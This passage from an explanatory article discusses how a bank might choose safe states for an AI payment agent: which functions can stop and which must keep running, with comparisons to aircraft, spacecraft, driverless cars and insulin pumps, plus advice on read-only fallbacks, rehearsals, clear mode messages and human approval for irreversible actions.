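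The designers of these pumps treated stopping as the cautious choice. A bank could make the same error by letting a fault in a minor feature shut off an essential one, for example by blocking card payments because the agent that sends payment alerts has crashed.

### Which bank functions can stop

A bank can classify a function by asking how customers would be affected if it stopped for an hour, then for a day. The answers below are judgements, and a bank would need to check them against its own contracts and deadlines.

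| Function | Fail-safe or fail-operational? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting products | Fail-safe | Nobody loses money if no offer goes out |
| Changing an address or a supplier's bank details | Fail-safe for a day or two | A delay is a nuisance, but a wrong change can send money to a thief |
| Refunding fees | Fail-safe for a few days, unless the customer is short of money | The bank can add interest later |
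| Deciding loans and reviewing possible financial crime | Fail-safe until the legal deadline approaches | Staff can work through a short backlog |
| Buying new investments | Fail-safe | The customer may miss a gain but takes on no new risk |
| Selling investments to limit a loss | Fail-operational | The price can keep falling while the agent is stopped |
| Sending scheduled payments | Fail-safe until the day's cut-off, then fail-operational | Late rent can cost a customer a fee or worse |
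| Approving card purchases and instant payments | Fail-operational | The customer may be standing at a till |
| Screening payments for fraud | Fail-operational | Releasing everything helps thieves, and holding everything stops honest customers |
| Blocking a lost card | Fail-operational | A thief can spend money every minute |
| Showing balances | Fail-operational | Customers use them to decide what they can afford |

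One agent may do several of these jobs, and a single safe state won't suit them all. Suppose an agent refunds fees and also blocks lost cards. Read-only mode would rightly stop the refunds, but blocking a card is also a write action, so customers couldn't use the agent to block their lost cards. The bank could leave card blocking on the gateway's permitted list, because a block protects the customer and is easy to lift. If the bank no longer trusts the agent at all, it needs a button in the app that blocks cards without the agent.

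The scheduled payments, like New Horizons, have a deadline. The payment agent's unsent batch can wait at 09:41 but not an hour before the cut-off, so the plan should state when the bank will release the payments it has checked, even if it is still looking for the cause.

### The payment agent compared

| System | Safe state | Who takes over | What people can undo | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
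| Airbus A330 | Alternate or direct law, still flying | The pilots, at once | A wrong climb or turn, given enough height and time | The pilots, through screens and alarms |
| Spacecraft | Safe mode, with power and radio | Engineers on Earth, often hours later | A change of settings or computer, but not a missed flyby | The ground team |
| Driverless car | Stopped, ideally off the road | Remote staff, then a roadside crew | A bad stopping place, but not an injury | Remote staff and passengers, and regulators after a crash |
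| Insulin pump | Preset background dose | The user | A wrong dose only in part, with food or more insulin | The user, by alarm, and the regulator if the fault is in the product |
| Bank's payment agent | Read-only mode | Staff or a simpler program | Transfers inside the bank, and many others if the recipient agrees | Affected customers, and regulators where the rules require it |

Banks can copy the practice of rehearsing a reduced mode. The pilots of flight 447 first experienced alternate law at high altitude during an emergency, and New Horizons' team first relied on its backup computer ten days before the Pluto flyby. A bank can give staff a share of real orders to handle each day more easily than an airline or a space agency could arrange equivalent practice. It should also occasionally switch the agent to read-only without warning the payments team, so that staff practise handling an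 unexpected switch.

Financial systems, like aircraft, also need to show clearly which mode is on and explain what it means. "Alternate law" meant little to a pilot who thought the aircraft couldn't stall, and "Restricted mode" on a payments screen would be no better. If the fallback form has no duplicate check, staff need to read "Duplicate check off. Compare each payment with the order before sending." The customer's app needs its own message, such as "We can't take new payment instructions in chat right now. Use the payment form."

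The comparison is limited because death and serious injury cannot be undone, whereas the bank can return $150 to each of 240 customers the same afternoon and pay their fees. A bank can therefore let its fallback take small risks that an aircraft designer could not. Monzo's backup, for example, approves payments from slightly old balances. A bank can also restrict an agent on weaker evidence than a pump should need to stop insulin, provided that something else is ready to send the payments.

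Some bank faults are more like physical ones because compensation can't undo the harm. A bank can't recall a customer's address once an agent has sent it to a violent former partner, and a refund in three weeks doesn't help someone who couldn't buy food or medicine this week. For those actions, a bank should apply the lesson car designers learned and have the agent wait for a person before it acts.
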